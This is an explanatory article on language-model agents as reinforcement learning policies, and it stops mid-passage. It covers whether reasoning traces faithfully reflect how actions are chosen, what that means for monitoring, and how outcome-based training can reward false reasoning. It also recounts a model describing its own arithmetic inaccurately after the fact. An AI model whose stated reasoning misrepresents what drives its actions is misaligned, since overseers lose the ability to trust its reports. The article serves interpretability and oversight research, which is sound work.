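# Language models as reinforcement learning policies and the faithfulness of their reasoning

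## Policies, written reasoning and faithfulness

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system to make a series of decisions. The system acts and receives a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A conventional policy is a neural network for one task that maps an observation directly to an action, without writing any text. A language model can also serve as a policy. It takes in a description of the situation, writes out some reasoning in ordinary language, and then produces an action in a fixed format that a program can execute, such as a command to a web browser.

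The written reasoning looks like an explanation of the action, and many researchers use it as one. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers on such reasoning from 2024 and 2025 and had a language model sort them by how heavily they relied on the reasoning. In about 22% of the papers, a method or a safety argument depended on the text reflecting what the model had computed.

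### Agents, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, the agent makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard loop between them in detail. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a reward (a single number) and its next observation.

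*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets a fallen tree in its lane. The observation is a set of camera images, and the action is a short path for the car to follow. The reward could be higher the closer that path is to the one a human driver took.

A single reward is a poor guide to a good decision, because braking now may pay off only several seconds later. The agent's target is therefore the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

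G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 now if it arrives in 15 steps and about 0.84 if it arrives in 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to get rewards sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

A policy gives each possible action a probability in a given situation, usually written π(a | s) for action a in state s. For a car approaching a fallen tree, a policy might put 0.9 on changing lanes and 0.1 on braking. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

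The mathematical model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a rule for the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The model also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, but often it doesn't. For example, a tree may hide a cyclist from a driver. When the agent sees only part of the state, or sees it noisily, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. Murphy gives the example of a robot in a maze whose camera shows a door. Many places in the maze could produce that image, and each may require a different action. Such an agent needs some memory of what came before. The simplest memory is a complete record of past observations and actions, which a language model can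 hold in its input text.

### What a reasoning trace is

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A paragraph of reasoning takes a few hundred of these steps. Because the draw is usually random, the model can produce different reasoning and take a different action when it faces the same situation again.

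A language model turns input text into probabilities for the next token through many layers of arithmetic. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The activations contain the intermediate results of this computation, most of which never appear in the text the model writes.

Researchers can recover some of the information in a model's activations with a probe. They run the model on many inputs, store the activations, and label each case with a fact of interest, such as whether a driving model's car went on to change lanes. Then they train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier works on new cases, the activations contained the information.

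A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use, as Mendi and Bent (2026) point out in *Why2Speak*. For example, a probe might recover the time of day from the activations of a driving model that ignores it when steering. Raw accuracy can also mislead. Mendi and Bent study an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide at each moment whether to speak. Speaking is the right choice at roughly 13% of moments, so a classifier that always predicts silence would match the right choice about 87% of the time.

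A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its action. The model samples it token by token, as it does any other text. This makes a trace unlike an ordinary program's log file, where a programmer has tied each line to the step it records. No mechanism copies the model's activations into words, so a trace can describe a calculation that never took place.

The trace can still affect the action, because each token becomes part of the input for every later token, including the tokens of the action. But the original observation usually remains in the input too. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes, one from the prompt through the trace to the answer and a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. Most of the dispute over reasoning traces is about how much of the information takes the shortcut.

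### The definition of faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition: an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. This definition predates the current interest in reasoning traces and covers explanations of language-processing systems in general. For a policy, the action takes the place of the prediction.

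Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledged that there was no agreed formal account of what a neural network's reasoning process is or how to compare it with a sentence. They found only a collection of tests resting on assumptions that the tests' inventors seldom stated. One assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This looks doubtful for policies, because a car that steers around fallen trees and a car that copies the vehicle ahead would behave identically on many roads.

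They also argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation short enough to read loses information, so a determined critic will always find a case where it does not match the model. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

Barez and colleagues define faithfulness in a way that is easier to apply to traces. A trace is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine to produce the output. It need not report every internal computation. This definition replaces "reflects the reasoning process" with claims about cause and effect that experimenters can check.

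### What faithfulness is not

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but misrepresents the model's reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model's inner workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

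Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves the policy's performance, and they treat this as independent of whether the reasoning is faithful. A reasoning trace could help for reasons unrelated to its content, since each extra token gives the model more computation before it acts. A trace may also accurately show how the policy reached a bad decision that it would have avoided by acting immediately.

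An explanation can also be useful to its reader without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of its input, supposedly to show the reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though every explanation would be false.

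Logical validity is more easily confused with faithfulness, perhaps because a bad argument feels like a bad explanation. Suppose the driving policy writes: "Closed lanes have traffic cones. This lane has traffic cones. So this lane is closed, and I should move over." The argument is invalid, since open lanes can have cones beside them too. But if the policy moves over because of that inference, the trace faithfully reports a mistake, which is useful to an engineer. If the trace instead gave a valid and plausible argument about a fallen tree while the policy was actually copying the car in front, it would be unfaithful.

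Barez and colleagues do not quite settle whether a faithful trace must contain correct reasoning. They list four conditions for faithfulness that they call jointly necessary: soundness (correct reasoning), causal relevance, causal dependence and completeness. But they also write that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. The second position is better. If faithfulness required correct reasoning, a trace that accurately reported a model's error could not count as faithful, and people most want a truthful account when the model has made an error.

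The last related concept is monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as how well an observer can use an AI system's actions, outputs and any other available evidence to tell what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Unlike faithfulness, which is a property of a particular explanation, monitorability depends on the whole system and the people or programs watching it. A policy whose reasoning traces are worthless may still be easy to monitor if its actions are few and simple. According to the review of earlier work in *Lie to Me* (2026), models can also appear faithful but be hard to monitor when their reasoning leaves out key factors.

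### Omissions and false causes

A trace can be inaccurate because it omits a cause or because it names something that wasn't a cause. Suppose the car moved over both because of the tree and because it saw the vehicle ahead swerve. A trace that mentions only the tree is incomplete. If the car was only following the other vehicle, and would have done so with no tree in the road, the same trace is false because it misstates why the policy moved the car over, even though the tree is there.

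Zaman and Srivastava (2025) emphasize this distinction in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. A language model's computation is spread over many components working in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of words. The trace has to compress the computation, so even an accurate account will omit some influences. They argue that the absence of a cause from the trace does not by itself prove the trace unfaithful.

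Barez and colleagues ask for completeness only in the loose sense of covering the critical causes, and they too separate accounts that are "lossy, not false" from accounts that are actively misleading. So the two papers are closer than their titles suggest, and they differ mainly on how much an omission should matter. That seems to depend on what is missing. A trace can skip a minor influence and still be a summary, but if it skips the decisive one, it will mislead its reader about what the policy would do next time, whatever we call it.

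### Reasoning before the action and explanations after it

People can also ask a model to explain an action after it has acted. The explanation may read just like a trace, which comes before the action and can help produce it. But because the explanation comes afterwards, it cannot have influenced the action and is at best an accurate report.

Discussions of faithfulness often mix explanations that a model gives on request with reasoning traces that it writes before answering. In a much-cited example, which Barez and colleagues retell, a model added 36 and 59 using lookup-like shortcuts along with other addition features, but when asked, it said it had carried digits in the schoolbook way. This is good evidence about explanations on request but weaker evidence about traces, because the description came after the answer. A model's explanation can even contradict its trace, as the title of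 *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) indicates.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning whose steps serve to justify a predetermined answer. Reasoning written before an action can still fit this definition if the model's activations had already fixed the action before the first word of reasoning appeared.

### The question to ask of a trace

The causal question about any trace is whether the action would have changed if the trace's text had been different or if the reason stated in it had been absent.

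The two halves call for different interventions. To test the text, an experimenter alters the trace and keeps the scene the same. Barez and colleagues suggest replacing a statement with its negation; if the answer doesn't change, the statement was irrelevant to it. Foutter and colleagues set a demanding standard for driving, under which overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must produce a path that turns right, and the camera images must have no way to restore the original choice. To test the reason, the experimenter removes the tree from the scene and leaves the trace alone. If the tree was why the car changed lanes, the car should now drive straight on.

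A policy can pass either test and fail the other. One policy might react to the tree directly from the images and also write a correct remark about it. The car would go straight if the tree were removed, but editing the remark would not change what the car does. This trace could count as faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, since it gives the right reason. It fails by the standard of Foutter and colleagues, or of *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, because the action did not depend on the text. Another policy might always do what its trace recommends, but recommend changing lanes because the car ahead swerved, while citing the tree as the reason. Without the tree, it would have cited something else and still changed lanes. In this case the text determines the action, but the stated reason is false.

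A policy assigns probabilities to actions and samples one, so two runs on an identical scene can differ by chance, and a single changed action is weak evidence that an intervention had an effect. A better test compares the probability of the action with and without the intervention. If removing the tree lowers the probability of a lane change from 0.9 to 0.1, the tree was most of the reason for the lane change. If the probability falls only to 0.85, the tree mentioned in the trace was a real cause but a very small one.

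## How a language model turns an observation into an action

A language model only produces text, so a policy that uses one needs a program to turn the observation into a prompt and another to turn the model's output into an action. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, call the whole system a Language Agent Policy. It has four parts: the language model, its sampling settings, a prompt template, and a parser that extracts an action from the text or reports that there is none. All four affect the probability of each action, so two agents with the same model but different parsers are, strictly speaking, different policies.

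### One decision, step by step

Dilkes and colleagues tried this design on Frozen Lake, a small game where the agent crosses a grid of ice tiles to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In one of their examples, the agent stands in the top left corner of a four-by-four grid. The goal is at the bottom right, and there is a hole immediately to the agent's right.

First, a program writes the situation as text. It lists the coordinates of the agent, the holes and the goal, then draws the grid with one letter for each object. A prompt template adds the rules of the game and instructions on how to reply.

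The model then samples its trace. The template specifies a short description of the situation, thoughts about what to aim for and avoid, and an explicit plan. Here the trace might mention the hole on the right and include a plan to go down.

The model then continues the same text by writing the word "Down" between two action tags. Its input at this point still includes the drawing of the grid, as well as the trace.

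When the model finishes its text, the parser finds the first pair of action tags and looks up their contents in a list of legal moves. If it finds "Down", the game moves the agent one tile, calculates the reward and produces a new observation. If the text has no action tags, or the word between the tags is not on the list, the parser returns a symbol for "no action" and a recovery rule applies. In this version of Frozen Lake, the rule keeps the agent where it is.

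Finally, the program prepares the next prompt. Many agents append the action and its result to the previous prompt, so the prompt grows with each step. Dilkes and colleagues instead build each prompt from the new observation alone, which works in Frozen Lake because the grid shows the whole state.

### The probability of an action

The policy's probability for an action combines the steps above:

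π(a | o) = Σ_z P(z | o) · P(parser reads a | o, z)

Here o is the whole prompt and z is a possible trace. The last term is the total probability, given o and z, of all the texts that the parser maps to action a. For example, a parser that ignores case maps both "Down" and "down" to the same move. The formula multiplies the probability of each trace by the probability of the action after that trace, then sums over all traces.

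A real model has far too many possible traces for anyone to compute this sum, so researchers estimate it by running the policy many times on the same observation and counting actions. The second factor is much easier to compute, because once a trace is fixed, the model's token probabilities give the probability of each action. If the program always takes the most probable token, as it did when Dilkes and colleagues evaluated their agents, the same prompt always leads to the same trace and action, so the sum has only one term.

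In *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured the probability of the trace and the probability of the action given the trace, for a model that takes images as well as text. They report logarithms of these probabilities, where 0 means certainty and a large negative number means the model was very unlikely to produce that exact text. Across five tasks, the average for the trace ranged from −2.2 in blackjack to −37.6. The average for the action, given the trace, rounded to 0.0 in four tasks and was −0.4 in the fifth, a simulated household. Nearly all of the randomness was therefore in the trace, and the action was close to certain once the model had written it.

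We can't conclude from these numbers that the trace decided the action. Zhai and colleagues' prompt leads the model to end its thoughts by naming the action it should choose, so we would expect the action to match. If the cards alone had been enough to make the model choose "stand", the action would also have been close to certain after any trace.

### Two policies with the same log

Suppose an agent stands at a door. It writes "locked" with probability 0.8 and "open" with probability 0.2. After "locked" it fetches the key with probability 0.95, and after "open" with probability 0.10. By the formula, it fetches the key with probability

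0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78

Now suppose there are 100 episodes, each with a different door and observation, in the same proportions. The model writes "locked" in 80 of them and fetches the key in 76 of those. It writes "open" in the other 20 and fetches the key in 2. At least two very different policies could have produced this log.

In policy A, the model chooses its action based on the word in its trace, so the observation affects the action only through that word. In policy B, the model chooses both the word and the action directly from the observation, and the word has no effect on the action. For example, 80 of the doors might have a red light on the lock, which makes the model write "locked" and, separately, fetch the key with probability 0.95. The other 20 have a green light, which makes it write "open" and, separately, fetch the key with probability 0.10.

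An experimenter can tell the two apart by overwriting "locked" with "open" in the 80 episodes, before the model writes its action.

| Original word in the trace | Episodes | Keys fetched in the log | Expected after overwriting, policy A | Expected after overwriting, policy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "locked" | 80 | 76 | 8 | 76 |
| "open" | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 10 | 78 |

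Policy A fetches the key in about 8 of the 80 episodes, down from 76, because the model now acts on "open". Policy B still fetches it in 76, because the red lights are still there. A real policy can fall between the two, and one that fetched the key in 42 episodes would be halfway.

The example depends on the observations differing between episodes. If all 100 episodes had shown the same door, policy B would have fetched the key equally often after either word, since the light would have been the same every time. When the prompt is fixed, only the sampled text varies between runs, so if the action still correlates with the trace, some part of the trace must be affecting it. Experimenters can test for this without editing the trace, but the test can't identify which words affect the action, and it fails if the model nearly always writes the same trace.

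### Choosing from a fixed list

The earliest systems of this kind avoided parsers. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) wanted a language model to direct a kitchen robot. A model asked how a robot would bring someone an apple might sensibly suggest buying one at a nearby store, which the robot could not do. Even with examples in the prompt, the model sometimes produced impossible actions or text that was hard to split into steps.

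The robot system SayCan chooses each action from a list of skills with short descriptions, such as "pick up the sponge", rather than having the language model write the action. It uses the model to compute how probable each description is as the next step, then multiplies that probability by the estimated chance that the robot would succeed at the skill from where it is. "Pick up the apple" may be a very likely next step, but its product is low if no apple is in view. The robot performs the skill with the highest product, the program adds that skill to the prompt, and the process repeats until "done" has the highest product.

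*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of scoring to make the language model itself the policy. Its method, GLAM, works in a text version of a grid world with six commands, including "turn left" and "pick up". For each command, the model computes the probability of each token given the ones before it, and the program multiplies these probabilities together. The program then divides each command's product by the sum of all six products, so that the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

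Multiplying token probabilities puts long actions at a disadvantage, since every extra token makes the product smaller. Take a five-token action whose tokens each have probability 0.6, and a three-token action whose tokens each have probability 0.5. The products are about 0.078 and 0.125. The shorter action gets 62% of the total even though each of its tokens is less likely. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, corrected for this in a method called TWOSOME by dividing the logarithm of each product by the action's length L(a):

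π(a | o) = exp(log P(a | o) / L(a)) / Σ_a′ exp(log P(a′ | o) / L(a′))

In the example this compares 0.6 with 0.5, and the longer action now gets about 55%.

Tan and colleagues found that counting length in words worked better than counting it in tokens. In their cooking game, the model splits "chop" into the tokens "ch" and "op". The first token usually had a probability between 0 and 20%, but given the first, the second had a probability of 90–99%. The second token carries almost no information, so counting it as a full unit of length overcorrects.

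Scoring guarantees a legal action because the model can only choose from the list. Tan and colleagues give the example of a model without such a list that, when asked for a tomato and lettuce salad, keeps trying to add cucumber and pepper that the kitchen doesn't have. Scoring takes more computation, because the model has to process every action on the list at every step. Carta and colleagues had to divide the list among several copies of the model running in parallel.

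Some tasks also have no list of actions to choose from. An agent that writes computer code or search queries, for example, must generate its actions freely. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, as Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10²² texts of five tokens.

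GLAM and TWOSOME also have no traces, so the formula has no sum over z and there is no explanation to test for faithfulness. Scoring can be combined with reasoning if the model writes a trace before the program scores a list of actions. The experimenter then gets the exact probability of each listed action given that trace, and can measure how an intervention changes it without hundreds of repeated runs.

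### Reasoning as a kind of action

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added reasoning traces to the loop, which it describes as enlarging the agent's set of actions. The agent can take any action the environment allows, and it can also write a piece of language, which the paper calls a thought. A thought does not change the environment or return an observation, and only becomes part of the context for later thoughts and actions.

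They did this mostly by prompting, without training the model. The prompt contained one to six examples in which a person had written thoughts alongside actions. To answer questions, the agent could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, or finish with an answer, and it wrote a thought before each action. In longer tasks such as ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, the model produced thoughts only occasionally and at no fixed interval.

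Adding thoughts to actions, as ReAct does, raised accuracy from 25.7% to 27.4% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several Wikipedia passages. Reasoning without any lookups scored higher, at 29.4%. ReAct's gains were larger in ALFWorld and a simulated online shop, where its success rates were 34 and 10 percentage points above those of earlier agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning.

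Yao and colleagues also suggested that people could read an agent's thoughts to see the basis of its actions, and edit those thoughts to correct it. Editing the thoughts works only to the extent that the agent resembles policy A. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later questioned whether the thoughts were responsible for the gains. It attributed performance in tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts with actions or the particular content of the thoughts.

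Mezghani, Bojanowski and colleagues (2023), in *Think Before You Act*, trained a small network by imitation to choose between thinking and acting. A scripted bot played a grid-world game, and the researchers turned the bot's internal subgoals into captions. The network learned to predict the captions and moves as a single sequence. When it plays, any caption it produces goes back into its input and any action goes to the game, so the network's output determines when it reasons.

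With captions, the network succeeded 85.2% of the time on the hardest level, compared with 73.6% without them. On an easier level it did slightly worse with captions, at 96.4% compared with 97.9%. The captions seem to have helped mainly where the agent had to plan several steps ahead.

### Parsers and invalid output

When a model generates text freely, its action can be used only if a parser can find it in the output. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses a loose format for a game in which the agent presses colored buttons for rewards. The model can reason in any form within a limit of 256 tokens, but its output must include a phrase such as "ACTION=blue". Zhai and colleagues asked for output in JSON, a text format made of named fields, with one field for thoughts and another for the action.

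If the parser finds no legal action, both systems choose one at random. Schmied and colleagues also subtract 5 from the reward to discourage the model from producing such outputs again. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) describes another option, which is to map the text to a legal action, for example the most similar one.

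These rules matter for faithfulness. Suppose there are five buttons, the parser fails 10% of the time, and the software then picks a button at random. This adds 0.02 to the probability of every button, whatever the trace contains. When the parser fails, the trace cannot explain the action, because a random number generator picked it. A study that compares traces with executed actions should count these steps separately, or it will attribute the software's choices to the model.

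Commercial agents usually act through tools, which are functions that the surrounding program can run for the model. A schema gives each tool's name, the fields it takes, the type of value each field accepts, and which fields are required. *Choosing a model*, by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a weather tool that requires a location and accepts an optional unit, either "celsius" or "fahrenheit". Anthropic inserts these schemas into the prompt, where the model reads them as text.

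OpenAI (2025) tells developers who run its downloadable gpt-oss models that describing a schema in the prompt influences the output but does not guarantee that the model will follow it. To enforce the schema, developers have to write a grammar and apply it during sampling.

This technique, constrained decoding, works one token at a time. Before each draw, a program checks which tokens could still lead to valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the remaining probabilities so they sum to one. Suppose the model has reached the unit field of the weather tool and gives "kelvin" a probability of 0.6, "celsius" 0.3 and "fahrenheit" 0.1 (treating each word as one token). The grammar doesn't allow "kelvin", so the program removes it, leaving "celsius" with 0.75 and "fahrenheit" with 0.25. If the model had argued for kelvin in its trace, the action would contradict the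 trace, even though the model's original probabilities favored kelvin. Constrained decoding guarantees only that the call has a valid form, so the model can still request the weather for the wrong city.

A parsing failure can also end the whole run. *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a user's report on a developer forum, describes an agent that handled short tasks well. On tasks that needed about five or more tool calls, it would eventually output a call that the software failed to recognize. The software then treated the raw text as the final answer and stopped.

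### A current agent's turn

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* follows Claude Opus 5.5 through a question about the weather in Paris. The model's first response has two parts. One is a block of reasoning, which observes that the user wants the current weather and that a suitable tool is available. The other is the structured action:

`{"name": "get_weather", "input": {"location": "Paris"}}`

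The model stops there. The developer's program runs the tool and gets a temperature of 88°F. It then sends the model the whole conversation again: the original question, the reasoning, the tool call and the result. The model continues from that text and answers the user.

In a longer task, one trace may have to cover several actions. Anthropic's example is a question that asks for the revenue from selling 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. The agent calls a calculator, which returns 7,500, then queries a database, which returns 5,200. In the older arrangement, the model reasons once at the start and queries the database without any new reasoning about the calculator's result. With what Anthropic calls interleaved thinking, the model can write a new trace after each result, so the database query can have its own trace that takes the calculator's answer into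 account.

Some actions have no reasoning trace. Claude may skip reasoning on simple requests. If a developer forces a tool call, some Claude models make the call without reasoning first, while the newest ones return an error. One agent's log can therefore contain actions taken in both reasoning mode and direct mode.

Developers may not see the trace even when there is one. In Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides the reasoning text by default, but developers can request a summary. Summarizing can also lose information, so a decisive reason missing from the summary may still have been in the trace.

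### Whether earlier traces stay in the prompt

After an agent acts, its software either keeps the reasoning trace for the next decision or discards it. Schmied and colleagues keep a record of recent states, actions and rewards but not the reasoning, whereas ReAct keeps every thought.

The rule for gpt-oss falls between these. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, if the model's last message was a tool call, the software should keep all the reasoning since the previous final answer. It should drop that reasoning once the model gives a new final answer, though the tool calls can remain. The unfinished plan may be useful while the model is working, but a user's next question usually starts something new.

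Developers have been moving toward keeping more of a model's earlier reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* described how the company's software automatically removed old reasoning after a cycle of tool use ended. By 2026, in an account of a caching change that had dropped Claude's earlier reasoning, Anthropic described keeping that reasoning in the conversation history as normal. OpenAI's *conversation state* describes an option for some models that carries reasoning from all earlier turns into the next one.

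If the software keeps old traces, o in the formula includes them. Suppose the agent at the door writes "locked", fetches the key and comes back. If the software keeps the trace, the word "locked" is in the next prompt and can directly affect the next decision. If the software drops the trace, the word can affect that decision only through its earlier results, such as the key the agent now holds. The reason for a fifth action may therefore be in the first trace, and anyone who reads only the fifth trace will miss it.

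The rules for returning traces also limit what outside researchers can test. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 fails if a developer edits an earlier message and then sends back reasoning from a later turn. So researchers can't change what the agent observed while leaving its reasoning in place. Such tests are much easier on models like gpt-oss, where the researcher controls all the text the model reads.

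## How reward trains the reasoning and the action together

Most methods for training language model policies with reward are policy gradient methods. The model produces a batch of rollouts, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) so that high-scoring rollouts become more probable. Each rollout contains reasoning traces as well as actions, so training changes the reasoning even when the reward depends only on the actions.

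### The policy gradient with a trace

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive these methods from a single objective, the expected reward:

J(θ) = Σ_x p_θ(x) · R(x)

Here x is a complete rollout, R(x) is its reward, and p_θ(x) is its probability when the model has parameters θ. Training needs the gradient of J, which is the direction in which to change θ so that J rises fastest. Nobody can sum over every possible rollout, but the identity ∇p = p · ∇log p turns the gradient into an average that a program can estimate by sampling:

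∇J = E[R(x) · ∇log p_θ(x)]

The probability of a rollout is a product of the model's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. Training therefore doesn't require a mathematical description of the environment, as long as the agent can act in it.

Two changes make the estimate less noisy. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so the method counts only later ones. It also subtracts a baseline, usually the average return from the same situation. The result is the advantage, A, which is positive when a choice turned out better than usual. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all the options always add up to one.

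For a single decision, the model first writes a trace z and then an action a. The probability of the pair is P(z | o) · P(a | o, z), so the logarithm splits in two and the decision contributes

A · [∇log P(z | o) + ∇log P(a | o, z)]

The policy gradient has one term for the reasoning trace and one for the action, and the same advantage multiplies both. When the advantage is positive, the update raises the probability of the trace and the action, whether or not the trace was true.

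Over many rollouts, some of these pushes cancel. In the example of the agent at the door, suppose the door is locked and fetching the key earns a reward of 1. Policy A chooses its action based on the word it has written, and its average reward is 0.78. After writing "locked", it fetches the key with probability 0.95, so the average advantage of that word is 0.95 − 0.78 = +0.17. After writing "open", it fetches the key with probability 0.10, so the average advantage is 0.10 − 0.78 = −0.68, and training therefore makes "locked" more common.

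Policy B reacts to the red light on the lock and fetches the key with probability 0.95 whichever word it writes, so both words have an average advantage of zero. A single rollout can still raise or lower a word's probability, but these changes have no consistent direction. Outcome reward therefore favors particular words in a trace only when they affect the result. When they don't, the words can still drift, because the same parameters produce both the trace and the action.

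### Eight rollouts

Methods differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the return from each point in the text, which lets every token have its own advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made popular in 2025, does without a critic. It samples several rollouts from the same prompt and compares their rewards. Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, give the advantage of rollout i as

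A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the agent faces the locked door eight times, gets through twice for a reward of 1, and fails six times for a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has one of −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
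| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal, no matter how much the traces differ in quality.

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a successful rollout has 194 tokens of reasoning and 8 tokens of action, all 202 get +1.73. Suppose one of two successful traces correctly says that the door is locked, while the other falsely says that picking up keys earns bonus points. Both lead the agent to fetch the key, so both get +1.73. A third trace might correctly identify the lock, but if the agent then drops the key on the way back, that reasoning gets −0.58. Ke and colleagues warn that checking only outcomes may encourage incorrect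 reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

PPO and GRPO both limit how much one update can change the policy. For each token, they take the ratio of its new probability to its old one and stop counting improvements once the ratio leaves a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If a token in a successful rollout had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 therefore doesn't improve the objective any further. This limit makes training steadier, but it applies in the same way whether the sentence containing the token is true or false.

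### How much weight the trace should get

A trace is usually much longer than the action after it, so it can dominate the update. To limit this, Zhai and colleagues scaled down the trace's term with a factor λ between 0 and 1:

log π(a | o) ← λ · log P(z | o) + log P(a | o, z)

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary split. Smaller values reduce the trace's share of the update, but the update then no longer exactly follows the gradient of expected reward. In a task where the model moves a number up or down to reach a target, training worked with λ between 0.3 and 0.5 but failed at 0.1 or below and at 0.7 or above.

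The failure at low values makes sense because the actions of Zhai and colleagues' model were nearly certain. A token with a probability near 1 has a gradient near zero, so an update can hardly change the action directly and has to change what the model writes beforehand. When they removed the reasoning traces entirely, success on the number task fell from 89.4% to 26.9%, but success in blackjack barely changed (40.2% with traces and 40.4% without).

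He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, applied a similar idea to text agents that act over many turns. Before training, action tokens made up 2.6% to 15.3% of their models' output. Their method, ActFocus, multiplies the update for each trace token by a factor α below 1 and gives extra weight to action tokens where a frozen copy of the model was uncertain. With PPO, ActFocus beat equal weighting in all eight combinations of task and model size. Success rose from 26.2% to 37.5% for the larger model in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and from 16.2% to 81.4% for the smallest model in a small version of Sudoku.

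He and colleagues argue that the useful training signal lies mostly in the actions. In Sokoban, the prompts on which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed tended to be those where the frozen model was less certain about the action tokens (a correlation of 0.54). They found no correlation for trace tokens, but they averaged over the whole trace of nearly 200 tokens, which could easily hide a few decisive ones. Their experiments also show that traces need some training. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the best value of α was 0.3, and training eventually collapsed when α was 0.

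Training the trace on outcomes can also make the reasoning much worse. *GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied Zhai and colleagues' approach to harder tasks, including a card game in which the agent must combine four numbers to make 24. The traces soon became repetitive and stopped reflecting the cards. In quite different situations, the model would write that it should append "10" to the formula, then append it. Wei and colleagues call this thought collapse. It also happened with a larger model, and doubling the length of training did not fix it.

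They say the collapse happens because nothing evaluates the thoughts. The trace does get a training signal, the same advantage as the action, but in a task where the agent nearly always fails, that signal carries almost no information about which sentence was wrong.

Their remedy trains the reasoning and the action differently. A second model checks each trace against the image and corrects it where necessary. The agent then learns to imitate the corrected trace, while PPO trains only the action tokens. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) replaces the costly outside model with a teacher made by merging earlier versions of the agent. Wei and colleagues report success rates three to five times those of earlier systems, and they say the method makes decisions more transparent. Higher success rates don't establish that, because the agent learns to write what a competent observer would say about the cards, which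 may or may not be what its action depends on.

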